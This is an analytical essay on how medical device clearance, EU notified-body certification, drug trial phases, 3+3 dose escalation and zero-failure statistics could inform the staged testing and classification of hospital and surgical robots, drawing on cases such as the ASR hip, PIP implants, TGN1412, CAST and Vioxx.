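*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman et al., 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71 percent) through 510(k) and approved 21 through premarket approval. Another eight were exempt from review.

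An FDA spokeswoman replied that this was unsurprising because most devices come through 510(k), and that most of the 19,000 cleared devices in the study had caused no problems. Zuckerman answered that a route meant for low and moderate risks should produce no high-risk recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Recalled Medical Devices Got Quicker Review* (2011). Some of these devices were on the wrong route. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 review, notes that 13 of the 80 belonged to Class III.

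Defenders of the 510(k) process cited low recall rates. Hall (2011) told the Senate's committee on ageing that less than 0.5 percent of the 510(k) submissions he studied had led to a Class I recall. In a copy of the testimony from the law firm FaegreBD, he adds that fewer than 9 percent of Class I recalls involved clinical risks that might have gone undiscovered, and concludes that more clinical testing would barely reduce recalls. A Battelle institute study, partly funded by the industry association AdvaMed, found that only 0.16 percent of 47,000 cleared devices had been in a Class I recall, according to DotMedNews' *Despite criticism, FDA process deemed safe* (2010).

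Dubin and colleagues later made the comparison properly, by following every device that entered the market from 2008 to 2017:

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Share with a Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |

After adjusting for time on the market, approved devices were 7.3 times as likely to have a Class I recall, so the FDA's spokeswoman was right about the arithmetic. But approved devices are more dangerous by definition, and the FDA watches them more closely after sale, so the difference doesn't show that clinical trials make devices worse. Learning whether the stricter gate helps would require comparing similar devices that had taken different routes.

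Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. FDA's record for one ASR XL cup, *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011), lists the cause as "Device Design" but classifies the recall as Class II, so a count of Class I recalls would omit it. The record covers 46 cups, but a count of recalls would give it the same weight as a recall of a product with tens of thousands of users. A robotics company that reports "no serious recalls" should also say how many people its robots worked among and who decides what counts as serious.

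The Institute of Medicine's committee avoided the dispute over rates by examining the legal test. It concluded that 510(k) clearance generally does not evaluate safety and effectiveness, and cannot be made to do so while the standard is similarity to an earlier device. It advised replacing the 510(k) process. According to MPO's *IOM Tells FDA to Scrap its 510(k) Review Program*, one committee member, the lawyer William Vodra, said the process worked adequately in the short term but was "asking the wrong question".

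The FDA rejected scrapping the 510(k) route, saying it was already making improvements, and AdvaMed objected to replacing it with something untried and unspecified. In Health Imaging's *AdvaMed maintains opposition to IOM 510(k) report*, the association adds that the committee itself had found no evidence that the process was failing. This reading is generous, because although the committee said it saw no public health crisis and that long clinical use gave some confidence in older devices, it also found the data on devices after sale too poor to judge their safety.

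Congress and the FDA kept the route but fixed some of its problems. In 2012 Congress simplified the procedure for moving the remaining older Class III device types to premarket approval. The FDA required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips in 2016, 40 years after the original law. In 2023 the agency proposed guidance that discourages manufacturers from using predicates with known safety problems.

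### Private certifiers and the PIP fraud

The EU has four main classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and no central agency that approves devices. Manufacturers certify most Class I products themselves. For the higher classes they pay a notified body, a private or semi-private organisation that a member state has authorised to audit factories and review technical files. Comparison with earlier products matters in the EU too. According to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, the ASR entered the European market on a claim of equivalence, as did its resurfacing version, which the FDA did not allow onto the US market.

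The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) defeated such a system when it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved file. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, audited the company for years without noticing. Auditors announced their visits, so staff could hide the industrial silicone and show them falsified records. The auditors' job was to check the quality system and its documents, and they did not test finished implants. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing. Roughly 300,000 or more women had received them. A court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

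In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old law to make surprise visits or examine devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU legislators closed much of this gap the same year. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples.

A substitution would be even easier to hide in a robot than in an implant, since two robots can look identical but run different models. Certifiers should therefore take machines from customers' sites without warning, check the digital fingerprint of the software and repeat some of the tests. Paying the certifier from a common fund would also help, because a firm that depends on a manufacturer's repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

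### Clearances for AI devices

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the US were cleared through 510(k), and most of them analyse images. A paper from August 2026 is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Chains of predicates have formed among AI devices as well. Of the 141 predicates that manufacturers used for AI devices cleared in 2024, 137 had themselves been cleared through 510(k), and 50 did not use AI, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

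Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3 percent) had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total. About 43 percent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no manufacturer-reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

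The link between validation and fewer recalls looks less certain in a later analysis. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of those without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. After the researchers adjusted for other features, however, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. The 43 recalled devices are too few to show how much a clinical study helps.

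Another result from Ren and colleagues may matter more for robots. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of stand-alone software. After adjustment, the recall rate was still about 4.5 times as high, with a plausible range of 2 to 11. Hardware adds parts that can break, and manufacturers may also find it easier to fix software without calling the fix a recall. The most common problems among recalled products involved how people used the device, and a test in which engineers operate the robot would miss many of these.

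### Surgical robots with some autonomy

Surgical robots are the closest thing to physically acting AI agents that the FDA has cleared in any number. Lee, Baker and colleagues searched nearly 38,000 records and found 49 cleared robots (*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, 2024). In 42 of them, the surgeon controls every movement. Four can carry out a preprogrammed action, and the other three can also draw up a plan for the individual patient. One of these three, the TSolution One, designs a cut from the patient's anatomy and mills the bone on its own while the surgeon watches.

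The FDA treats all 49 surgical robots as Class II, a practice that dates to 1993, when it cleared a robotic arm that held a surgeon's camera. Forty-four of the robots went through 510(k) and five through De Novo. Only 19 had clinical data in their files, including the three most autonomous, so reviewers or manufacturers seem to have wanted more evidence as autonomy rose, even though the class stayed the same. Lee, Baker and colleagues still warn of "predicate creep", in which a series of small steps leads from a camera holder to a machine that cuts. They also found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning that does not appear in the FDA summaries.

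Class II is defensible for these robots because a surgeon approves the plan and can stop the machine. How much protection this gives depends on the procedure. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) describes laser eye surgery in which the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the laser then cuts in a programmed sequence. The paper puts bone milling at level 4 of its autonomy scale, but Lee, Baker and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3 of theirs. Since specialists disagree on the number for the same kind of machine, a regulator shouldn't base a class on the number alone. Lee, Baker and colleagues reach a similar view because a highly autonomous robot that harvests hair follicles can do less damage than a simpler one near the spine.

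The FDA may issue more guidance on AI and surgical robots. It has put both on its list of priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### What a general-purpose robot is for

Device classes depend on knowing what a device is for, and a ward robot that accepts any spoken request has no intended use in the usual sense. Its manufacturer could write "for carrying linen" on the label, but a nurse could still ask it to help a patient out of bed. When doctors use an ordinary device outside its label, a trained person decides whether the new use is sensible, whereas the robot's model may simply comply with the request.

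The FDA has faced a similar problem with generative AI, which can answer almost any medical question. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that health officials are weighing new rules for such devices and that some lawyers doubt the agency has authority over products that can do a doctor's work. A competence assessment, somewhat like a doctor's exams, could replace a list of uses. It would suit a robot only if it covered physical accidents as well as the quality of answers.

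There are at least three other ways to class a general-purpose robot. Classing it by task stays closest to existing law. Each task gets its own class and evidence, and any unlisted task counts as high-risk until someone shows otherwise, just as a device without a predicate starts in Class III. This approach requires a robot that reliably refuses unlisted tasks. It also requires a sensible definition of a task, because "fetch an object" could cover both a pillow and a syringe.

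A classification based on force and speed is easier to check because an inspector can measure both with instruments. US rules already do something similar for patient lifts, putting those that run on mains electricity in Class II and the rest in Class I. But a slow, gentle robot can still do serious harm, for example if the Berlin delivery robot brings one patient's tablets to another. Limits on force address what Kim and colleagues call action safety, but not decision safety.

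The third option is to consider the worst credible harm, meaning the most serious injury the robot could plausibly cause given its strength, reach and what it has access to. The table applies all three methods to an imaginary ward robot, with rough judgments of the risk.

| What the robot does | By task | By force and speed | By worst credible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries linen with its arm locked | Low | Low | Moderate, if it knocks over a frail patient |
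| Fetches gloves with its arm free | Low | Low | High, if it pulls out an infusion line |
| Brings tablets to a bedside | Moderate | Low | High, if the wrong patient takes them |
| Steadies a patient who is standing up | High | High | High, if the patient falls |

The worst credible harm seems the best basis for a robot's class, because it doesn't depend on what the manufacturer says the robot is for. It also gives developers a reason to limit what the robot can do. A developer could move a robot down a class by locking its arm or keeping it away from medicines, as long as something other than the model enforces the limit. Unlocking the arm would then move the robot into a higher class and require new evidence, even if its software had not changed.

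Manufacturers would fairly object that "credible" is a matter of judgment, and that a cautious regulator can imagine a disaster for almost any machine. A regulator could respond by publishing a list of accidents that applicants must consider, drawn from reports on similar machines. Manufacturers would also fairly object that most robots with a useful arm would end up in the top class, where the cost of approval favours large companies. Lee, Baker and colleagues foresee this problem for highly autonomous surgical robots too. To reduce it, the regulator could use worst credible harm to set the class, then ask for evidence only on the tasks that a hospital wants, with all other tasks blocked.

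Clearance is usually a single step, however well a regulator chooses the class. Once the ASR hip was cleared in August 2005, DePuy could sell it to any hospital in the US. The clearance did not require the company to start with, say, 100 patients and wait for the results.

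## Clinical trial phases as a way of limiting exposure

A drug company could not have done what DePuy did with the ASR hip, because it has to test a new drug in clinical trial phases. It gives the drug to a few dozen people, then to a few hundred and then to a few thousand, and the results from each phase have to justify moving on to the next.

### From animals to thousands of patients

Before anyone takes a new drug, its developer tests it on cells and animals to find out how a body processes it, which organs it damages and at what dose. US developers send these preclinical results to the FDA, along with manufacturing details and a plan for the first human trial. The FDA has 30 days to review them. It can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, for reasons such as unreasonable risk to participants or unqualified investigators.

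The table's phase descriptions come from FDA's *Step 3*, which also gives rough pass rates. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives a second set, covering 2014 to 2023.

| Phase | Main question | Participants | Pass rate (FDA) | Pass rate (Norstella) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | 70% | 47% |
| 2 | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its side effects? | Up to several hundred patients | 33% | 28% |
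| 3 | Does it benefit patients, and does it cause rarer or slower harm? | 300 to 3,000 patients | 25–30% | 55% |
| 4 | What happens after approval? | Several thousand patients | – | – |

The sources give different success rates for Phases 1 and 3 but nearly the same rate overall. Multiplying the FDA's rates gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 6 to 7 percent chance of getting past Phase 3, and Norstella puts the chance of approval at 6.7 percent. The differences may come partly from the dates, since Norstella's Phase 1 rate was over 75 percent in 2006–08 and has since dropped below 40 percent. The rates also reflect business decisions, because companies abandon some drugs that would sell poorly against rivals. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that success rates have been stable overall more recently.

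On either set of figures, 77 to 87 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 never reach Phase 3, so only a minority of candidates are tested in the largest trials. If every robot passed its first gates, that would be a reason to doubt that the gates were working.

Human trials have to do this much filtering because preclinical work predicts so little. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) looked at treatments for acute injuries that had worked in small rodents. Of 83 drug therapies, three became new approved drugs for the injury studied. Under a looser definition seven succeeded, but six of those later showed major safety problems that the preclinical studies had missed. Across all diseases, *Six decades of evidence* (2026) puts the failure rate in human trials at roughly 80 to 91 percent since the 1960s and attributes about 77 percent of reported failures to biology. The paper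 replies to a critic who gives more weight to economics and how companies run their trials, so the exact share is in dispute. Robot developers, who test in simulators and mock wards, should likewise expect some systems that succeed there to fail in real use.

### Consent, comparison and the power to stop

An ethics committee must approve the plan for a trial before participants join. Researchers explain the purpose, the risks and the alternatives to each participant, who then gives informed consent and can leave at any time.

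Most Phase 3 trials also have a comparison group, which receives a placebo or the existing treatment. Researchers assign patients to groups at random, and where possible neither the patients nor their doctors know who is in which group. Without a comparison group, a doctor whose patient has a heart attack during a trial cannot tell whether the drug caused it. A hospital testing a ward robot would have the same problem. Patients also fall on wards without robots, so the hospital would need to compare its count of falls with the count on similar wards that have no robot.

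Since the doctors don't know who is taking what, someone else has to watch for harm. A data monitoring board of independent experts sees the results for each group during the trial and can recommend stopping it. The stopping rules have to account for how many times the board checks the results. If the board applies an ordinary 5 percent significance test at five points during a trial of a drug that does nothing, it has about a 14 percent chance of wrongly finding an effect. Boards therefore require stronger evidence to stop a trial early on, though they usually require less for harm than for benefit.

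### The 3+3 rule

Phase 1 trials also control exposure within the phase, by raising the dose in steps. The most common method in cancer research is the "3+3" rule. Its earliest source is a chapter from a course held in Brussels in 1972. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* reports that 74 percent of trials from 2020 to 2022 used the rule, down from 88 percent in an earlier review.

Doctors treat three patients at the starting dose, one at a time and at least seven days apart, as *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* describes. They watch for a dose-limiting toxicity, which is a side effect serious enough to count against going higher. What they do next depends on how many of the three have one:

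- None: the next three patients get the next dose up.
- One: three more patients get the same dose, and the dose rises only if none of them is harmed.
- Two or three: the dose does not rise.

Suppose a dose seriously harms a share p of the people who take it. The chance that it passes is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

where the first term is the chance that all three patients escape harm, and the second is the chance that exactly one is harmed and the next three escape. For a dose that harms 30 percent of people, this gives

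0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 = 0.494

So a dose that seriously harms nearly a third of patients passes about half the time.

| True share harmed | Passes after three patients | Passes after six | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 19.7% | 70.9% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49.4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

Cancer researchers find this less alarming than it sounds because they generally expect a higher dose to do more against the tumour. They conventionally tolerate serious toxicity in up to about 30 percent of patients, according to *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*. A hospital could not accept a robot that injured anywhere near that share of patients. Yet a robot that injured one in every 100 patients it helped out of bed would pass a 3+3 test 99.9 percent of the time. The test can catch a large risk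 before many people are exposed to it, but it cannot show that a machine is safe.

Small changes to the rule matter a great deal. *Tolerogenic dendritic cell-based treatment for multiple sclerosis (MS)*, a protocol for two Phase 1 trials, adds patients one at a time and lets the dose rise if the treatment harms none of three patients, one of four or two of five. A dose that harms 30 percent of people would pass that test about 84 percent of the time. The protocol partly makes up for this by letting the dose rise only after everyone in the group has completed three months of follow-up and an independent board has found the results satisfactory.

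Waiting matters because short tests miss harms that take time to appear. A 3+3 trial typically counts only toxicities in the first cycle of treatment, about 28 days, and *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* warns that newer cancer drugs may cause harm later. It also cites a reanalysis of 22 trials that used the 3+3 rule, in which two alternative statistical methods would have picked the same maximum dose in only 55 and 64 percent of the trials. The chosen dose therefore often depends on the method, though the reanalysis doesn't prove that the alternatives are right.

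### What a robot's dose would be

A drug's dose is a single number, and cancer researchers generally assume that a higher dose is more toxic. But a robot's operator can increase at least four things: the robot's speed, its force, its autonomy and the number of people near it.

Speed and force behave most like a dose, because a faster or stronger machine generally hits harder.

Autonomy is harder to treat this way. Lee, Baker and colleagues rate surgical robots on a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy), but risk may not rise as trials move up the scale one level at a time. A robot that handles nearly everything but occasionally needs a nurse to take over can be more dangerous than one under constant remote control, because the nurse has stopped paying attention. A trial that found level 2 safe and level 3 unsafe would therefore not show that level 4 was even more dangerous.

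Adding bystanders multiplies exposure and also changes the robot's task. A robot that can steer around an obstacle in an empty corridor may have nowhere to go and no clear view of the floor when a dozen visitors are in the way.

If each of the four has three settings, there are 81 combinations, far too many to test one by one. An operator could get from the lowest to the highest in eight steps by raising one setting at a time, and would then know which change had preceded an accident. Raising speed and autonomy together saves a step, but the operator could no longer separate the two changes if an accident followed. Even the eight-step route leaves most combinations untested, so an approval should cover only combinations the robot has already worked at.

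The trial would also need an equivalent of the dose-limiting toxicity. Injuries should be too rare to appear in a small group, so the operator would have to count lesser events, such as contact above a set force or a person having to jump aside.

### TGN1412, CAST and Vioxx

On 13 March 2006, at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells. Two others received a placebo. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as high. Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, and all six men had the drug in their blood before the first reactions were clear. Their immune systems released large amounts of inflammatory signals, and within a day several of their organs were failing. All six survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

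Later research found that the T cells mainly responsible for the reaction lack the drug's target in monkeys, so no dose would have revealed the danger in tests on them. So many men were harmed because of the dosing schedule, and a day's gap between the first man and the second would probably have spared most of the others. British experts who reviewed the trial recommended such gaps, along with much lower starting doses for drugs of this kind. The equivalent for robots is to switch on one machine and wait before switching on the rest, even if the simulations went well.

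The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, showed that suppressing extra heartbeats was a faulty measure of a drug's benefit. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The investigators admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had been shown to suppress, then gave them either the drug or a placebo. In April 1989, on the advice of the monitoring board, they stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the extra beats.

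Here the comparison group and the monitoring board both worked. The mistake, made years earlier, was to treat fewer extra heartbeats as evidence that patients would live longer. The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is quicker to obtain than the outcome that matters and is used in its place.

Merck's Vioxx went on sale in the US in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than its rivals. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, called VIGOR, reported four to five times as many heart attacks among people on Vioxx as among those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and VIGOR could not show whether this was true because it had no placebo group. Merck was also running a placebo-controlled trial of about 2,600 people to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. That trial showed that the drug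 roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US.

The warning about Vioxx's heart risk came a year after launch, from a trial of ordinary size. The drug is therefore only partly an example of a harm too rare to find before wide use, though people often cite it as one. After approval, nobody was obliged to stop and decide whether sales should continue. Nobody had decided in advance how many heart attacks would suspend sales, or who would run the placebo trial if a doubt arose, and millions of people kept taking the drug for four years while the argument went on.

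### Benchmark scores as surrogate endpoints

A robot's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is also a surrogate endpoint. A developer reports that a robot completed 95 percent of the tasks, and a hospital takes this as a sign that patients will be safe around the robot.

*Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* reports that biological measurements helped Pfizer raise its Phase 2 success rate from 19 to 53 percent, largely by identifying weak drugs sooner. But according to the review, such a measurement can serve as a surrogate for the real outcome only after researchers have validated it for a defined use.

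In CAST, the drugs suppressed the extra beats by changing the heart's electrical signals, and the same change could set off a fatal rhythm. Similarly, a change that improves a robot's benchmark score could make the robot more dangerous. If the benchmark has a time limit, a developer can raise the score by making the arm move faster, but a faster arm hits people harder and would injure more of them.

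Medical AI has already had milder versions of this problem. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease matched specialists on past images, but in clinics in Thailand, where nurses often had to take the photographs in poor light, it rejected about a fifth of them. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026) says that better recognition by software that labels anatomy during gallbladder surgery may justify further study, but can't be assumed to reduce bile duct injuries. Major bile duct injuries are rare, so testing whether the software prevents them will probably take trials at many hospitals and years of follow-up.

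Validating a robot benchmark would require showing that robots with higher scores injure fewer people when doing the same kind of work. Few robots have worked on hospital wards long enough to provide that evidence. Until it exists, a high score is a reason to begin testing a robot in a ward trial, and a low score is a good reason not to.

### IDEAL and other phases for things that are not drugs

Surgeons ran into the limits of drug-style trials long before robot makers did. The result of an operation depends on who performs it and how often they have done it before, surgeons keep modifying the technique, and patients or surgeons with a strong preference may refuse to let chance decide, as *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains. In 2009 a group of researchers proposed the IDEAL framework as an alternative. Its name comes from its stages:

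- Idea (stage 1): proof of concept in fewer than ten carefully selected patients.
- Development (2a): a few more selected patients, while surgeons refine the technique.
- Exploration (2b): wider use, in which more surgeons learn it and researchers agree on what a trial should measure.
- Assessment (3): comparison with existing treatment, at random if possible.
- Long-term study (4): surveillance for late or rare problems.

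A 2019 update to IDEAL added a preclinical stage 0. IDEAL differs from the drug phases mainly in that surgeons may change the treatment during the early stages if they report each change, but should settle on a stable version before the comparison.

*The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Medicine*, extended the stages to robots. It involved 81 researchers from 12 countries, according to UCLH (2024), the London hospital group where Marcus works. For robots that contain AI, it recommends examining the AI separately, then testing in simulators, then moving to the first patients. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper from a society of surgeons, endorses this sequence. Under the framework, evaluators should consider the surgeon, the patient and the health system as well as the device.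 IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) goes further and calls static, one-off evaluation "redundant" for robots whose AI and autonomy keep developing.

IDEAL is good advice, but manufacturers can ignore it, and a framework of stages limits exposure only if someone can stop a company from moving to the next stage. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that most surgical robots had published evidence only up to stage 2b, and that only Intuitive, the maker of the da Vinci robot, had completed every stage. This is partly because new entrants have had less time. But hospitals were already buying their machines, and the review includes the IDEAL chair's view that competition pushes companies to sell before the evaluation is complete.

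In 2025, You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues proposed that hospitals also put their AI software through trial-like phases, including tools that the law does not treat as medical devices. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes the four phases. In Phase 1, the software runs on old records, or in "silent mode" on new ones, where doctors don't see its predictions. Phase 2 connects it to live hospital data but lets few staff see the results. In Phase 3, several departments use it and the hospital compares it with normal care, as Stanford and Mass General Brigham did with software that drafts notes from doctors' conversations. In Phase 4, the hospital monitors the tool continuously and can remove it.

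Silent mode is attractive because it puts nobody at risk, and engineers can partly reproduce it with robots. A person drives the robot by remote control while the model proposes each movement, and engineers compare the proposals with what the person did. This works for predictions about patients because each prediction stands alone, but a robot's movements build on one another. If the model would have reached two centimetres further left than the person did, the camera would have seen different images from then on, and the recording cannot show what the model would have done next. Silent mode can therefore reveal a bad model, but even after a good result, the model's first real movement remains untested.

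### Two pigs and a humanoid

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of preclinical evidence. A surgeon at a console removed the gallbladders of two live pigs using a Unitree G1, the small humanoid that Ding and colleagues put behind a light curtain. The robot held instruments designed for human hands and made no decisions of its own.

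The team tested the humanoid in steps before using it on pigs. On the bench, the instrument tip strayed 1.3 mm from a straight line, close to the roughly 1 mm of established surgical robots, but 10.4 mm from a circle 80 mm across. Next, 13 surgeons moved pegs on a training board, which took an average of 118 seconds with a da Vinci robot, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held instruments. The results may overstate the humanoid's advantage over hand-held instruments. The usual time limit for this exercise is 300 seconds, but even senior surgeons averaged 450 by hand, possibly because the wristed tools were unfamiliar and they had only about five minutes of practice.

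Before operating, the team set three conditions for abandoning the robot: instability in the animal's blood pressure or circulation, poor vision or too little room to continue safely, and a technical fault that made the robot unsafe. None occurred. Time at the controls fell from 56 minutes in the first operation to 32 in the second, and staff had to position or recalibrate the robot four times instead of eight. The second pig had some bleeding from the liver and a small bile leak. No clip applier fitted the robot, so a person clipped the duct and artery by hand. That person also did most of the assisting, and a second humanoid held the camera only briefly. The robot sometimes overheated. Four members of the surgical team rated its readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5.

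This is a respectable stage 0 result, and other robot developers should also set their conditions in advance. Two operations are little evidence of how often the robot would fail. A robot that forced surgeons to abandon 30 percent of operations would still complete two in a row 49 percent of the time. The second operation was faster, but with one surgeon and no comparison group, the reason could be practice, better preparation or an easier gallbladder.

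The kind of test also determined which problems could appear. Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, had a remotely controlled G1 hold the camera during a sinus operation on a cadaver. The view stayed steady and the surgeon finished the procedure, but he saw signs in the image that the robot was pressing hard on the surrounding tissue, which would have put a live patient at risk. The controls gave the operator no sense of touch. A cadaver does not bleed or breathe, so it could not show the problem the San Diego team met in pigs, whose breathing shifted the points where the instruments entered the body. The team had to filter the robot's estimate of those points to prevent unsafe movements. In both studies, a person controlled the robot. Handing control to a model would change the treatment, and testing would have to start again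 near the beginning.

### Where the analogy breaks

A drug's molecule stays the same after its trial, but a robot's model may change within weeks. *From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) adapts IDEAL to clinical AI to account for such changes. It recommends that developers lock one version for the comparative trial and send each major update back to a suitable earlier stage. It also recommends that hospitals set thresholds in advance for stopping the software or returning to the previous version. However, retraining can have unintended effects, so the developer may not know which updates are major until after testing them.

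Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, object to freezing models. They point out that a language model's behaviour changes with its instructions and users even when its weights stay the same, and they would let medical AI keep learning in use under constant monitoring. Their precedent is the adaptive trial, which uses each patient's result to choose the next patient's treatment. This gives their proposal only limited support, because an adaptive trial changes who gets which dose but not the drug itself. The closest robot equivalent would keep the model fixed and use the results to set how fast the robot may move and how many people may be near it. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that for surgical robots and systems with no human supervisor, the risks of continual learning might outweigh the benefits.

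Consent is harder to carry over from drug trials, which put their risks mainly on people who have agreed to them and who may benefit. A hospital robot also endangers visitors, cleaners and nearby patients, who have not agreed to the risk and may not be able to move away. Asking everyone to sign a form is impractical, and posting a notice on the door does not amount to consent. US rules allow some emergency research on patients who cannot consent, such as people in cardiac arrest, if the researchers first consult the community and publicise the study. This is only a partial precedent, because those patients may benefit from the treatment, while most bystanders would not benefit from the robot. A fairer rule for bystanders would be to keep the added risk close to what they already face from trolleys and wheeled beds, put someone who represents them on the monitoring board, and keep some routes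 and rooms free of robots for people who object.

Drug trials also rely on people being different from one another. One patient's bad reaction usually leaves the next patient unharmed, and doctors have time to notice. Robots that share a model can all fail at once. If 1,000 robots each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone on a given day, they will cause about one injury a day. If the risk instead comes from a shared fault, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of making every robot injure someone, the average is the same. But years would typically pass without an injury, and then 1,000 would happen in one day, too quickly for any stopping rule to prevent them.

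The shared model also weakens the evidence. The 3+3 calculation multiplies probabilities because it treats each patient as an independent test. Three identical robots in the same corridor will tend to pass or fail together, so the second and third add little evidence. To get variety close to that among patients in a drug trial, an operator would have to vary the wards, floors, lighting and people giving instructions, and count those conditions rather than the robots.

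## How much testing a gate needs

A hospital can't determine a robot's injury rate from a ward trial that ends without an injury. The robot may be safe, or the trial may have been too short to reveal the robot's faults. The hospital can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the rate, but after a short trial that limit is usually much higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

If a robot causes harm at a steady rate of r events per hour, the chance that it causes none in T hours is

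e^(−rT)

Testers conventionally reject any rate that would have produced so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives rT = 2.996, so the highest rate that survives is

r = 3.0 / T

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who sees no injuries in 1,000 hours can be 95 percent confident that the injury rate is no higher than three per 1,000 hours. The Berlin delivery robot was tested for 22 hours in a mock ward. Even if nobody was hurt, that test can exclude only rates above about one injury every seven hours.

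The 95 percent means that a robot with a rate above the limit would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that a robot is safe once it has passed. That probability also depends on what share of the robots tested have rates above the limit.

An injury during the test raises the upper limit on the rate r. With one injury, the tester has to add the chance of exactly one to the chance of none, so the equation becomes e^(−rT)(1 + rT) = 0.05 and the limit is 4.74/T. With two injuries, it is 6.30/T.

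All three limits assume constant conditions and an unchanged system. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes a message making this point from Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability. The assumption about conditions often fails for robots. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that a two-armed robot cleaned up a spill successfully in 80 percent of 50 trials with a towel and mug like those in its training data, but in only 28 percent of trials with a checkered towel and a taller mug. Because such small changes can affect performance this much, 1,000 failure-free hours on one ward are weak evidence about how a robot will perform on another.

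### Miles and working hours

Suppose a driverless car covers 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, a distance similar to what California's permit rules require. The rule of three excludes only rates above 60 injury crashes per million miles. According to safety data from the driverless taxi company Waymo, human drivers in the cities it serves have about 3.77 per million miles, including an allowance for crashes not reported to the police. The test therefore excludes only cars at least 16 times as dangerous as a human driver. A car ten times as dangerous would still have a 15 percent chance of completing the test without injuring anyone.

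One possible benchmark for a robot that works among people is the rate at which workers already get hurt. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) puts the US private-industry rate for 2025 at 2.3 cases per 200,000 hours worked. The table applies the rule of three to this and other rates.

| Rate to match | Harm-free use needed |
|---|---|
| Injuries and illnesses in transportation and warehousing (4.4 per 200,000 hours) | 136,000 hours |
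| Injuries and illnesses in health care and social assistance (3.2) | 187,000 hours |
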